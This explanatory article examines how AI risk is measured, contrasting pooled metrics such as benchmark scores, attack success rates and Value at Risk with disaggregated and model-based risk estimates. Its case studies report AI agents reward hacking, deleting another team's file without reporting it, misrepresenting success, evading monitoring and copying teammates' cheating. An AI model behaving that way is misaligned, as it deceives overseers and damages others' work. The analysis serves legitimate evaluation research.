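# Limits of quantitative risk metrics and context-aware alternatives in AI risk assessment

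## Risk, risk metrics and context

AI risk assessment estimates what harm an artificial intelligence system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Developers use it to decide whether to release a model, companies to decide whether to buy one, and regulators to decide what to require of both. The result is often a single score or rating, such as a test score, the share of attacks that got past a model's safeguards, an expected loss in dollars, or a level of "low" or "high". A single result is easy to compare and track over time. Critics object that it leaves out the circumstances that determine whether anyone gets hurt, and they propose other forms of assessment to supplement or replace it. Most of the vocabulary in this dispute is older than AI and comes from engineering, insurance and computer security.

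### Hazard, harm and expected risk

A hazard is a source of possible damage, and a harm is damage that occurs. Suppose a clinic gives an AI assistant access to its patient records so that the assistant can book appointments. The access is a hazard. If an outsider tricks the assistant into sending out the records and then sells them, the patients suffer a harm. The causal path from hazard to harm (access, trick, leak, sale) is a scenario. Its probability is how likely the whole path is to occur, and its severity is how bad the resulting harm would be.

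The meaning of "risk" varies by field. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that economists sometimes use the word for variability under uncertainty, while safety engineers use it for the probability of an event together with its consequences. AI assessment has mostly adopted the engineers' meaning. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, likewise says an assessment should establish the severity and likelihood of a potential harm.

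"Combination" leaves open how to combine. The usual way is to multiply. In *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026), the risk of a single scenario is its probability times its consequence, and taking all scenarios together gives the total risk of the system. Where "taking together" means plain addition, the result is the expected risk:

R = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + … + pₙ × cₙ

Here p is the probability of each scenario and c its severity. Say the clinic faces, over one year, a 50% chance of an outage that costs $20,000 and a 0.1% chance of a leak that costs $10 million. The outage contributes 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000. The leak contributes 0.001 × $10,000,000, which is also $10,000. The expected risk is $20,000 a year. (The "over one year" matters. A probability without a period or a number of uses attached to it means very little, and the formula does not supply one.)

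The two halves of that sum are equal, but no sensible manager would treat them alike, because the clinic can budget for an outage, whereas a $10 million loss might close it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which underlies much engineering practice, defines risk in a way that keeps the two apart. It breaks the question of risk into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. A single number can only summarise that set, and very different sets can share a summary. The paper also extends the definition to cover uncertainty and completeness, since assessors may doubt their own likelihoods and their list may lack a scenario.

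In insurance mathematics, *Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) treats risk as having two dimensions, magnitude and propensity, because a claim can be risky through frequent small losses or through a rare catastrophe. Tail risk is the part of the risk that lies in rare but very severe outcomes, or in the worst-affected cases.

### Four families of risk number

Benchmark scores are the most familiar family of risk metrics. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share of them on which a model succeeds or misbehaves. Anyone with the tasks can repeat the test on another model. A score is closer to a measure of hazard than of harm. A model that solves more hacking exercises could do more damage, but the score doesn't account for who will use it or against what. Even the model's ability can be hard to infer from its score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every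 Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating, such as looking up published solutions.

An attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that succeed under a given test procedure. Results can look very different when counted per red-teamer (a person making the attempts) instead of per attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, lists 157,308 successes in 5.7 million public red-teaming messages, or 2.8% per attempt. But 1,179 of the 4,508 red-teamers, or 26%, succeeded at least once. The larger figure is more relevant to someone worried about determined attackers. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. On the tracker's chemical-weapons test, attacks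 on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have a success rate of 1.4% within one attempt. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%.

Loss modelling comes from cybersecurity and insurance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and describes the leading method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk. Analysts split cyber risk into how often attackers strike, how vulnerable the target is and how much loss a successful attack causes. They assign each factor a probability distribution, and a computer samples repeatedly from the distributions to estimate the overall risk. Unlike a benchmark score, the result is an estimate of harm, but it is only as good as the distributions used to produce it. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method's designers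 had human attackers in mind, whose habits are fairly stable. Quantitative risk models for AI, which attach probabilities and severities to the steps of a scenario, are meant to address this limitation.

Levels are the fourth family. Some assessors get them from a risk matrix, a table that crosses likelihood categories with severity categories. Others reach them through a longer analysis. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which assessors work through hazards and causal pathways to produce banded estimates, write down their assumptions, and finish with a report card. Levels are expressed in words but work like coarse numbers, since they rank cases and group unlike cases in the same band.

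### One rate from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan's tracker provides a good current example of a pooled figure. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human involvement) finds a shortcut that satisfies the automatic check without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

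GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, 50.9% and 62.8%. The large gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is informative because every model faced the same tasks and counting rule, and the developers did not run the tests. The order of models with similar rates is much less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers nearly the whole range between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

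Different patterns of behavior can produce the same average. A rate of 8.0% could come from an agent that cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or from one that cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company whose work resembles those two scenarios would want to know which. Readers can check this in the results Gray Swan publishes for each environment, but people mostly cite the headline rate.

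The count also does not measure severity. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. That run and a harmless case of score-tampering each count as one. The ranking also does not carry over to other hazards. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

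The rate does not measure the probability of harm. Many readers will infer that small cheats predict trouble where the stakes are higher, as Cawley (2026) states in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. That inference may well be right. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But it is still a hypothesis about how behaviour carries over from one setting to another, and 25 test scenarios cannot settle it.

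### What context includes

Context means the facts about a system's use that affect harm: who uses it, for what, on whom, and with what access, safeguards (limits within the system) and defences (protections in the world around it). Context can differ greatly between two deployments of a chatbot, even when both use the same model.

| | Online shoe shop | Clinic advice line |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Customers | Patients, some of them ill or confused |
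| For what | Delivery dates and returns | Questions about medicines |
| Who bears an error | The customer and the shop | The patient |
| Access | Order records | Patient records |
| Safeguards | A filter for abusive language | A rule that sends urgent symptoms to a nurse |
| Defences | Staff can refund a purchase | A pharmacist checks any change of dose |

Suppose that the chatbot receives 10,000 questions a month in both the shop and the clinic, and answers 1% of them wrongly, which makes 100 wrong answers in each place. In the shop, a wrong answer costs about $20 to put right, so the expected loss is $2,000 a month. In the clinic, the pharmacist catches 95 of the 100, and one in five of the rest leads to hospital treatment at $10,000, so the expected harm is one patient and $10,000 a month. Without the pharmacist, the same error rate would lead to 20 patients in hospital and a cost of $200,000.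 These numbers are invented, and dollars are a poor measure of injury, but the same arithmetic applies to any hazard that people or procedures can stop before it causes harm.

The example also overstates the metric's usefulness by assuming that the error rate is a fixed property of the model, which it often is not. When Kouremetis added an instruction that spelled out prohibited conduct and warned of automatic failure, cheating across the 22 models fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though for four of the models a stricter prompt raised it. Other agents' behaviour can also change the rate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw a cheat accepted, 94% then cheated. In networks of 256 agents,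 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These are laboratory results, but they mean that a rate measured on a lone agent under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in a team.

### Three contrasts

Complaints about "quantitative metrics" tend to run together three things that can vary independently.

An AI risk assessment can consist of numbers or words. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) compare the two approaches to a medical examination, in which a doctor takes the patient's pulse and also asks how the patient feels. They argue that numbers allow comparison across systems, while a qualitative assessment is broader and can reveal problems that a fixed set of tests would miss. They also think numbers can reflect context, since a good summary metric should give a component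 more weight when the use case makes it more important.

Assessments also differ in whether they pool results or disaggregate them, reporting them separately for groups, tasks or conditions. This choice is independent of whether the results are numerical. For example, Gray Swan's results for each environment are numerical and disaggregated, while a verdict of "high risk" on a whole product is verbal and pooled.

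Testing a model alone differs from testing a system in use. *The Singapore Consensus* defines a model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and a system as one or more models together with components such as interfaces and content filters. Jackson and colleagues model the risks of systems because tools and interfaces change what a model can do. Testing in use also involves real people doing real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and severe cases of evaded monitoring in around 2%. These rates come from real use, so the objection that Gray Swan's rate comes from test scenarios does not apply to them. They are still pooled, however, so an objection to averages applies to both Zhang's rates and Gray Swan's.

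These contrasts have led to four positions. Some critics hold that aggregate numbers discard information that could change which option a decision-maker should choose. Defenders of quantified risk argue that crude numbers call for better models that show their uncertainty. Others want assessors to study AI systems where people use them. A fourth group would base decisions on scenarios and on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Many people hold more than one of these views. The remaining disagreements are about how much information aggregation loses in practice, whether anyone can estimate the probability of rare, severe harm, whether qualitative judgement is reliable, and who chooses the weights and thresholds.

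## The case that aggregate numbers discard what decisions need

The argument against aggregate numbers is that they can omit differences that matter to a decision. A metric assigns each situation a value, and because there are far more situations than values, many situations share one. Someone who sees only the value has to treat those situations alike, and if two of them call for different decisions, that person will choose wrongly in at least one. Nobody disputes that situations share values, but whether those situations call for different decisions remains open and depends on both the metric and the decision.

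### One failure rate, two deployments

Suppose a tax office wants to put an AI assistant on its website, and testers report that it answers 2% of filing questions wrongly. The error rate could be 2% for everyone, or it could be 1% for the nine tenths of users who are employees and 11% for the tenth who are self-employed (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%).

Say each answer saves the office $1 of staff time and each wrong answer costs $20 to put right. The assistant then pays for itself wherever its error rate is below 5%. Over 100,000 questions, the net savings are:

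| | 2% for everyone | 1% for employees, 11% for the self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Offer it to everyone | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Offer it to employees only | $54,000 | $72,000 |
| Offer it to nobody | $0 | $0 |

The best choice is different in each column, and the office can't tell from the pooled rate which column it is in. If it thinks the two are equally likely, its best option is to serve employees only, for an expected $63,000. With the breakdown, it would choose correctly in either case and expect $66,000. The office should therefore pay no more than $3,000 for the breakdown.

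If the website can't tell who is self-employed, the office can only offer the assistant to everyone or to nobody, and offering it to everyone is better in both columns. The pooled rate is enough for that decision if the office cares only about the total. An office with a duty to serve the self-employed as well as it serves everyone else would still need the breakdown. Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about AI evaluation in general in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*. They argue that benchmarks of reasoning, reading and mathematics miss what deployment does to marginalised or poorer groups, and that developers end up serving an imagined average user.

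### What the theorems guarantee

The general result behind the example is the data processing inequality. Let Z be what the decision-maker wants to know, X the full test results, and T a summary that someone computes from X alone. Then

I(Z; T) ≤ I(Z; X)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No averaging, weighting or rescaling can give T information about Z that X lacks.

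The two sides are equal when T is a sufficient statistic. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that once the summary is known, the distribution of the full data no longer depends on the unknown quantity. For example, someone estimating a coin's chance of landing heads needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses, because the order of the results adds no information. This assumes that every toss had the same chance of landing heads. If somebody swapped the coin for a different one halfway through, the order would matter. A pooled error rate is like the count of heads. It is sufficient if every question carries the same chance of error, and the tax office doesn't know whether that is true.

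Mutual information counts a fact whether or not anyone would act on it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) restates a result from the early 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell that connects information to decisions. One signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other by processing it or adding noise, without knowing the true state of the world. The pooled error rate is a garbling of the group rates, since anyone who has those rates and the size of each group can compute it. Blackwell's theorem is that a decision-maker who responds optimally never expects to do worse with the original signal than with the garbling, whatever their prior beliefs and the stakes. The tax office's $66,000 against $63,000 is a small example of this.

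The converse of the theorem also holds. If one signal is not a garbling of another, it is strictly more useful for some decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by showing that suitable payoffs must exist. Many pairs of metrics, such as the overall error rate and the worst group's error rate, can't be computed from each other, so each is the better guide to some decisions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) draws the same conclusion about AI assistance in medical classification. Without Blackwell dominance there is "no context-free ranking", and the preferred system can change with the threshold at which doctors intervene. Which summary of AI risk is best therefore depends on the decision it is used for.

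Blackwell's guarantee covers only people who respond optimally to what they learn, so critics can easily overstate it. Many real decisions follow fixed rules, and Iqbal and Rainforth show that more informative data can do harm under such a rule, for example when a regulator applies a test that it chose in advance. Suppose a regulator bans any system whose measured error rate exceeds a limit, and a safe system has a 5% chance of exceeding it through bad luck. If the regulator replaces one pooled check with 20 independent group checks, each with the same 5% chance, and bans any system that fails one, a safe system's chance of a ban rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The breakdown contains everything the pooled figure did, yet where most systems are safe the regulator may well do worse with it. For rules that depend on the beliefs the data justify, more informative data is guaranteed not to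 raise the loss on average exactly when the expected loss is a concave function of those beliefs.

A breakdown also can't supply facts that nobody collected. Even if Gray Swan published every run from its cheating tests, the clinic with the advice line would not learn how many errors its pharmacist catches, because no pharmacist took part. Complaints about missing context are often about what the assessors tested, and better reporting of the same tests won't resolve them.

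### Losses beyond the 95% line

An average blends everything together. Other metrics leave part of the picture out altogether, and the best known is Value at Risk, which banks use to describe possible losses. A 95% Value at Risk of $1 million over a year means that the loss will be $1 million or less with a probability of 95%. Take two AI systems whose losses look like this:

| | System A | System B |
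|---|---|---|
| 90% of years | $0 | $0 |
| 9% of years | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1% of years | $2 million | $100 million |
| **95% Value at Risk** | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Expected loss** | $110,000 | $1.09 million |
| **Average of the worst 5%** | $1.2 million | $20.8 million |

A company with $10 million in reserve can afford the worst year of System A. System B would bankrupt it about once a century. The Value at Risk is the same for both because it marks where the worst 5% begins and is unaffected by how bad things get after that. (The expected loss does separate them here, though as the clinic's outage and leak showed, it can also be equal for very different risks.)

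This problem has long been known in finance. Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, showed how it causes serious trouble for concentrated loan portfolios and for currency holdings in a market crisis. The usual remedy is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, which is shown in the last row of the table. In 2019 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, described it as making up for Value at Risk's shortcomings on extreme losses. The current rules in the BIS's *Internal models approach* require it from banks that use their own models to calculate capital for market risk. However, Yamai and Yoshiba found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than Value at Risk for the same accuracy. For System B, even 100 years of data would have a 37% chance of containing no $100 million loss.

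*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes a version of value at risk for AI. Its motive is sensible, since too many organisations manage AI risk with checklists and colour-coded matrices, and a loss model would make them combine privacy, fairness, accuracy, robustness and security in a single scenario. In the worked example, attackers tamper with the data behind an automated selection system so that it favours men over women. The model assumes one to ten attempts a year, with direct losses of $1,000 to $8,000 per successful attack. Fines and judgments of $4,000 to $14,000 follow in 60% to 100% of cases. Across 1,000 simulations, the mean annual loss was $55,884 and the 90th percentile was $87,879.

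Enríquez discarded simulated results below the 10th percentile and above the 90th because the extremes were unstable, then took the 95th percentile of the remainder. The result, $81,589, appears as the "worst annual loss" at 95% confidence. But the 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of the whole (10 + 0.95 × 80), so about one simulated year in seven was worse than the reported figure, where most readers would expect one in twenty. Even without the trimming, a 95th percentile would not show how large the losses beyond it are.

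The inputs would have kept catastrophes out anyway, because with at most ten attacks a year and at most $22,000 lost in each, no simulated year could cost more than $220,000. The women whom the system passes over enter the model only through the fines. Enríquez does this deliberately, arguing that harm to people's rights is hard to measure and that regulators will eventually have to put a price on it. That is reasonable for predicting a company's costs, but it makes the figure an odd measure of harm. The figure would fall if the company moved somewhere with laxer enforcement, even though just as many women would lose out. *The Singapore Consensus* argues more broadly that methods borrowed from insurance suit risks that translate easily into money, but can miss those that come from interactions between risks or from systemic factors that are hard to quantify.

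A better calculation could drop the truncation, widen the inputs and report expected shortfall, so the example is an argument against this calculation more than against modelling AI losses.

### The same mean from three different systems

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this argument for AI benchmarks. Testers might score a model on the same 100 items twice, changing the conditions the second time, for example by adding irrelevant text to each question. The usual summary is the average change in score. Reynolds constructs three cases in which this average is exactly zero.

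In state A, no item's score changes between the two conditions. In state B, 50 of the 100 items improve by 0.20 and the other 50 get worse by 0.20. In state C, no score changes, but ten items have an expected loss of 0.80 under both conditions, on a scale where 1 is the worst. A buyer who needs steady answers to particular questions should accept A and avoid B. Although C is stable, it should worry a buyer who needs to avoid serious errors, because it fails badly on the same ten items each time.

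If testers also report the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, they can distinguish state B, which scores 0.20, from A and C, which score zero. No measure of change can separate A from C, because nothing changes in either, so testers also need to measure absolute loss. Reynolds checked this with a simulation in which the worst tenth of items had a true expected loss of 0.80 and a true change of zero. The estimates were 0.7911 and 0.0013. Both were nearly right, so the problem is choosing the wrong quantity, which more precise testing would not fix. The three states are invented, and the paper makes no claim about how common they are, though researchers have measured cancelling changes like those in state B in real benchmarks.

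Reynolds distinguishes two further questions about totals that combine several scores, whether the scores are commensurable and whether they are compensable. Scores are commensurable if a difference on one has the same meaning as a difference on another, so that adding them makes sense. Putting a law score and a mathematics score on a scale from zero to one does not make them commensurable, because a gain of 0.05 may be trivial in one and large in the other. Scores are compensable if a gain on one may make up for a failure on another. The tax office's errors are commensurable, since it can price every wrong answer at $20, but no unit of measurement can determine whether savings on employees may offset mistakes in the tax returns of the self-employed. A weighted sum assumes that its scores are both commensurable and compensable, and its weights contain value judgements that readers seldom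 see.

Pooling can also make a system look worse than it is for a particular use. In another constructed example, a law firm wants at most 3% of its AI-drafted memos to contain a substantive defect after a lawyer has checked them. It finds one defective memo in 200 test requests about termination clauses and 18 in 200 about reasonable notice. Reynolds has the firm assess the two separately, so the assistant passes for termination clauses (the defect rate is below 2.35% with 95% confidence) and fails for reasonable notice. If the firm had pooled the results, it would have seen 19 defects in 400 memos, or 4.75%, and might have stopped using the assistant for termination clauses as well.

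A pass/fail label is the most compressed summary of a test result, and it omits the cause of a failure. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) notes that the same recorded failure can come from a lack of ability, an overcautious refusal, conflicting instructions, a broken tool or an ambiguous policy, and a developer would fix each of these differently. The paper's small pilot also shows how an average can hide important cases. A language model graded 54 outputs, and its labels matched Reynolds's between 66.7% and 98.1% of the time, depending on the kind of judgement. But it matched none of Reynolds's labels on the outputs marked as a safety risk. Agreement looked high because most outputs were unremarkable. Reynolds still accepts pass/fail labels when what is being tested is stable and there is a justified rule for acting on the result.

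### Findings that do not form a chain

Decision-makers rarely act on one number. They combine a model's benchmark score with a study of how well people catch its mistakes to make a prediction about the finished work. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* mainly argues that each of these steps can be well supported even when the prediction has no support.

Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant documents, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. If the tool fails to find a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include looking for missing cases, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective. Both findings remain true, because the benchmark did not test searching and the review study counted only fabrications. Multiplying 90% by 99%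 therefore doesn't give the reliability of the checked memos.

Vendors of legal research tools have made this kind of mistake. They advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the products drew on authoritative databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered test by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries on tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

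Findings can fail to combine even when they concern the same systems and the same requests. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft and Z the state of the memo after review. The correct prediction is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

with the sum running over the possible states d of the draft. The first factor is the chance of a given final result for a given draft from a system with that score. A review study usually estimates something simpler, P(Z | D), which averages over all the systems. The substitution is safe if the score gives no extra information about the outcome of review once the state of the draft is known.

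The damage can be large when that condition fails. Suppose a weak system produces 180 defective drafts, nearly all with invented citations, and a strong one produces 20, all of which omit an important case. Reviewers catch 178 of the invented citations and two of the omissions, for an overall catch rate of 90%. Applied to each system, that rate predicts 18 surviving defects from the weak system and two from the strong one. In fact, two survive from the weak system and 18 from the strong one, so a firm that relied on the pooled rate would buy the worse system for its purposes. The prediction can be corrected from existing data if the researchers recorded the type of each defect, but otherwise someone has to run the study again.

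Reynolds suggests an easier option, in which the firm tests its own tool on its own requests with its own reviewers. This direct evidence replaces the chain, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark score was a good predictor, since a firm that tests one system has only one score to compare.

### Insufficient for which decision?

Every report loses information, and written summaries sometimes lose it less visibly than numbers do. A ten-page narrative about the tax office's assistant would leave out nearly everything in 100,000 conversations, and the data processing inequality applies to writing that narrative as much as to computing an average. The fact that numbers discard information is therefore not a reason to prefer words.

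The claim that matters is the narrower one that a given metric is insufficient for a given decision. A critic can establish this by describing two plausible situations that have the same metric value but call for different choices, and showing that the harm from a wrong choice outweighs the effort of telling the situations apart. The tax office example meets this test if and only if the office can identify its self-employed users.

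Gray Swan's average cheating rates are more useful for some decisions than others. A company choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 for a wide mix of work would gain little from a breakdown by scenario, because their averages are about 50 percentage points apart. A company choosing between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon for one narrow task could easily pick the wrong model, because their averages are close and could hide cheating concentrated in a few scenarios.

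The test also limits what critics can reasonably ask of developers. Reynolds proposes that developers keep records detailed enough for someone with a specific use in mind to check that use later: the score on each item, the prompts and tool settings, the scorers' decisions and the exact version of the model. They would not have to publish everything, since raw results may be private, proprietary or too large. Where they can't release the records, an independent auditor could examine them under controlled access. This costs money, and a low-stakes drafting aid may not justify spending much.

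## The case for quantified risk

Defenders of quantified risk accept much of this criticism, including that a benchmark average is a poor guide to harm. They want to replace it with a better numerical estimate, built from the ways harm could happen and stated with its uncertainty. They argue that such an estimate lets people compare risks, work out what a safeguard is worth, find exactly where they disagree, and discover when they were wrong.

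### Facts, preferences and dependencies

Most of the argument for quantified risk comes from fields older than AI. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) argues from examples in medicine and spaceflight. Her first objection to qualitative assessment is that it mixes facts with preferences. An expert who calls a risk "serious" could mean that the event is likely, that it would do great damage, or that the expert would not take the chance personally, and listeners can't tell which. A probability is a claim about the world, so people can agree on it even if they differ in how much risk they would accept.

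One of Paté-Cornell's examples is a house in an area with a 1 in 70 chance of an earthquake each year. The owner can reinforce the house for $5,000 a year, insure it for $30,000 a year, or do nothing. Heavy damage costs $2 million, and an insured owner still pays $100,000 of any damage.

| | Average annual cost | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | about $18,600 | $5,000 | $2,005,000 |
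| Insure | about $31,400 | $30,000 | $130,000 |
| Do nothing | about $23,400 | $0 | $2,000,000 |

An owner who wants the lowest average cost reinforces the house against earthquakes. The most cautious owner buys insurance, and the owner most willing to gamble does nothing. All three agree about the earthquake risk, and in Paté-Cornell's view none of them is making a mistake, because there is no correct attitude to risk. But only the first owner can decide from the average cost alone. The other two need to know the range of outcomes, so Paté-Cornell wants analysts to report the chance of exceeding each level of loss, not only the expected loss.

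Paté-Cornell's second complaint is that qualitative assessment neglects dependencies. The probability that two safeguards both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If each fails once in 100 uses and the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 uses. If they share a power supply, so that the second fails half the time when the first does, both fail once in 200 uses, which is 50 times as often. An assessor who describes each safeguard as "reliable" doesn't convey this difference. Quantitative analysts can also miss it, and Paté-Cornell lists unchecked assumptions of independence among their classic errors.

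Her study of anaesthesia illustrates what the approach can achieve. Severe accidents, meaning death or brain damage, happen in about one operation in 10,000. Worry about anaesthetists who abused drugs or alcohol had prompted the study, but routine problems such as distraction and incompetence accounted for more of the risk in the model. The researchers estimated that regular recertification would cut the risk by 23% to 29%, yearly simulator training by 16%, closer supervision of trainees by 14%, and shorter shifts by 6%. A 16% cut would prevent about 16 severe accidents in a million operations, which a hospital can weigh against the cost of the training days. The percentages depend heavily on expert opinion, since the researchers had statistics only for the overall accident rate and the events that trigger accidents.

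Paté-Cornell also describes an analysis of the roughly 25,000 heat-resistant tiles on the US space shuttle. It produced a map of where a lost tile would be most dangerous, which the maintenance team used. It also estimated that tile failure would destroy about one mission in 1,000. One reviewer rejected the study because it was not based on "data", by which he meant past missions lost to tile failure, and there had been none. The analysts had instead combined what they knew about debris, heat and the systems under each tile. They had also considered a better attachment for the insulation on the external fuel tank, which NASA did not adopt. In 2003 a piece of that insulation hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and the crew died on re-entry. One accident can't confirm a rate of one in 1,000, but the analysts had identified the right weakness before the accident.

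### Why test scores are only inputs

This reasoning implies that AI benchmark scores do not measure risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* states that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output.

Jackson and colleagues extend the criticism to most current practice. Leading AI developers test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if those capabilities exceed a set threshold. Because nobody estimates the risk itself, it is unclear how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Testing one capability at a time also misses dangerous combinations, such as when a model is only moderately good at each of two things that are dangerous together.

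Jackson and colleagues argue that safety cases don't fill the gap because they are not meant to cover every way a system could do harm or to estimate how likely each one is. They would keep safety cases and use risk models as part of the evidence in them. They also find the existing quantitative studies too scattered. Researchers tend to quantify whatever they have data on, while others write scenarios without probabilities.

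Jackson and colleagues conclude that scenarios without numbers cannot support defensible thresholds. Developers' safety policies often refer to "meaningful uplift", meaning that a model would give real help to someone trying to, say, build a weapon. Two competent assessors could disagree indefinitely about whether the same evidence shows meaningful uplift. US aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can compare a design's estimated failure rate with that limit.

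This argument is persuasive for limits on the amount of risk, but not every useful limit is of that kind. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* surveyed five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure. For example, a rule that no single fault may disable the brakes does not require a probability estimate. The critics also have a stake, because people who developed each of the three modelling approaches described below co-wrote the Jackson paper.

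### From a scenario to an expected loss

The most detailed of these approaches comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It estimates how much AI adds to a risk that already exists, and has six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Modellers combine types of attacker, target and method of attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, of which they keep a few that are plausible, representative and likely to change with AI.
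2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** Modellers use past incidents to estimate each quantity in a world without AI, and a specialist reviews the results. To test one reviewer, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities that they sent him. He objected to all three.
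4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** For now these are mostly benchmarks, with the tasks ranked by difficulty.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts consider an AI model for which a given task is the hardest that it can reliably solve, and estimate what each quantity would be if attackers had that model. They give a lowest plausible value, a highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. After discussing their answers with each other, they estimate again.
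6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer turns the answers into probability distributions and simulates the whole scenario many times.

The underlying formula is a product:

annual risk = N × A × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts per attacker per year, p₁ to pₖ the success probabilities of the stages, and D the damage per success. Each p after the first is conditional on success at the stage before it.

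Murray and colleagues represent doubt about a probability by fitting a Beta distribution to each expert's answers. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, with two parameters that set its centre and spread. For quantities that can exceed 1, such as damage, they use a stretched version called a PERT distribution, which runs from a minimum a to a maximum b, peaks at m, and has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, a method also used in cybersecurity loss models. A computer repeatedly samples from the curves and multiplies the values in each draw to show which totals are plausible. With several experts, each draw takes all its values from one expert's curves, so it never mixes one person's pessimism with another's optimism.

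### A worked example

A garden centre lets an AI agent order its plants. Twelve times a year, a supplier switches from selling a plant singly to selling it in boxes of 24. Sometimes the agent overlooks the change and orders 24 times as many plants as it should, the manager approves the order without noticing, and the supplier refuses to take the surplus back. There is no attacker, so the 12 changes replace N × A. All the figures are invented.

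| | Distribution | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent overlooks the change | Beta(2, 6) | 25% | 5% to 52% |
| Manager then approves the order | Beta(8, 8) | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| Supplier then refuses a return | Beta(16, 4) | 80% | 64% to 92% |
| Loss on the surplus plants | $12,000 × Beta(20, 4) | $10,000 | $8,400 to $11,300 |
| **Expected loss per year** | | **$12,000** | **$2,300 to $27,400** |

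The mean is 12 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $10,000. The range comes from the spread of the four distributions, assuming that errors in the estimates are independent. The top of the range is about 12 times the bottom, even though none of the estimates looks unreasonable.

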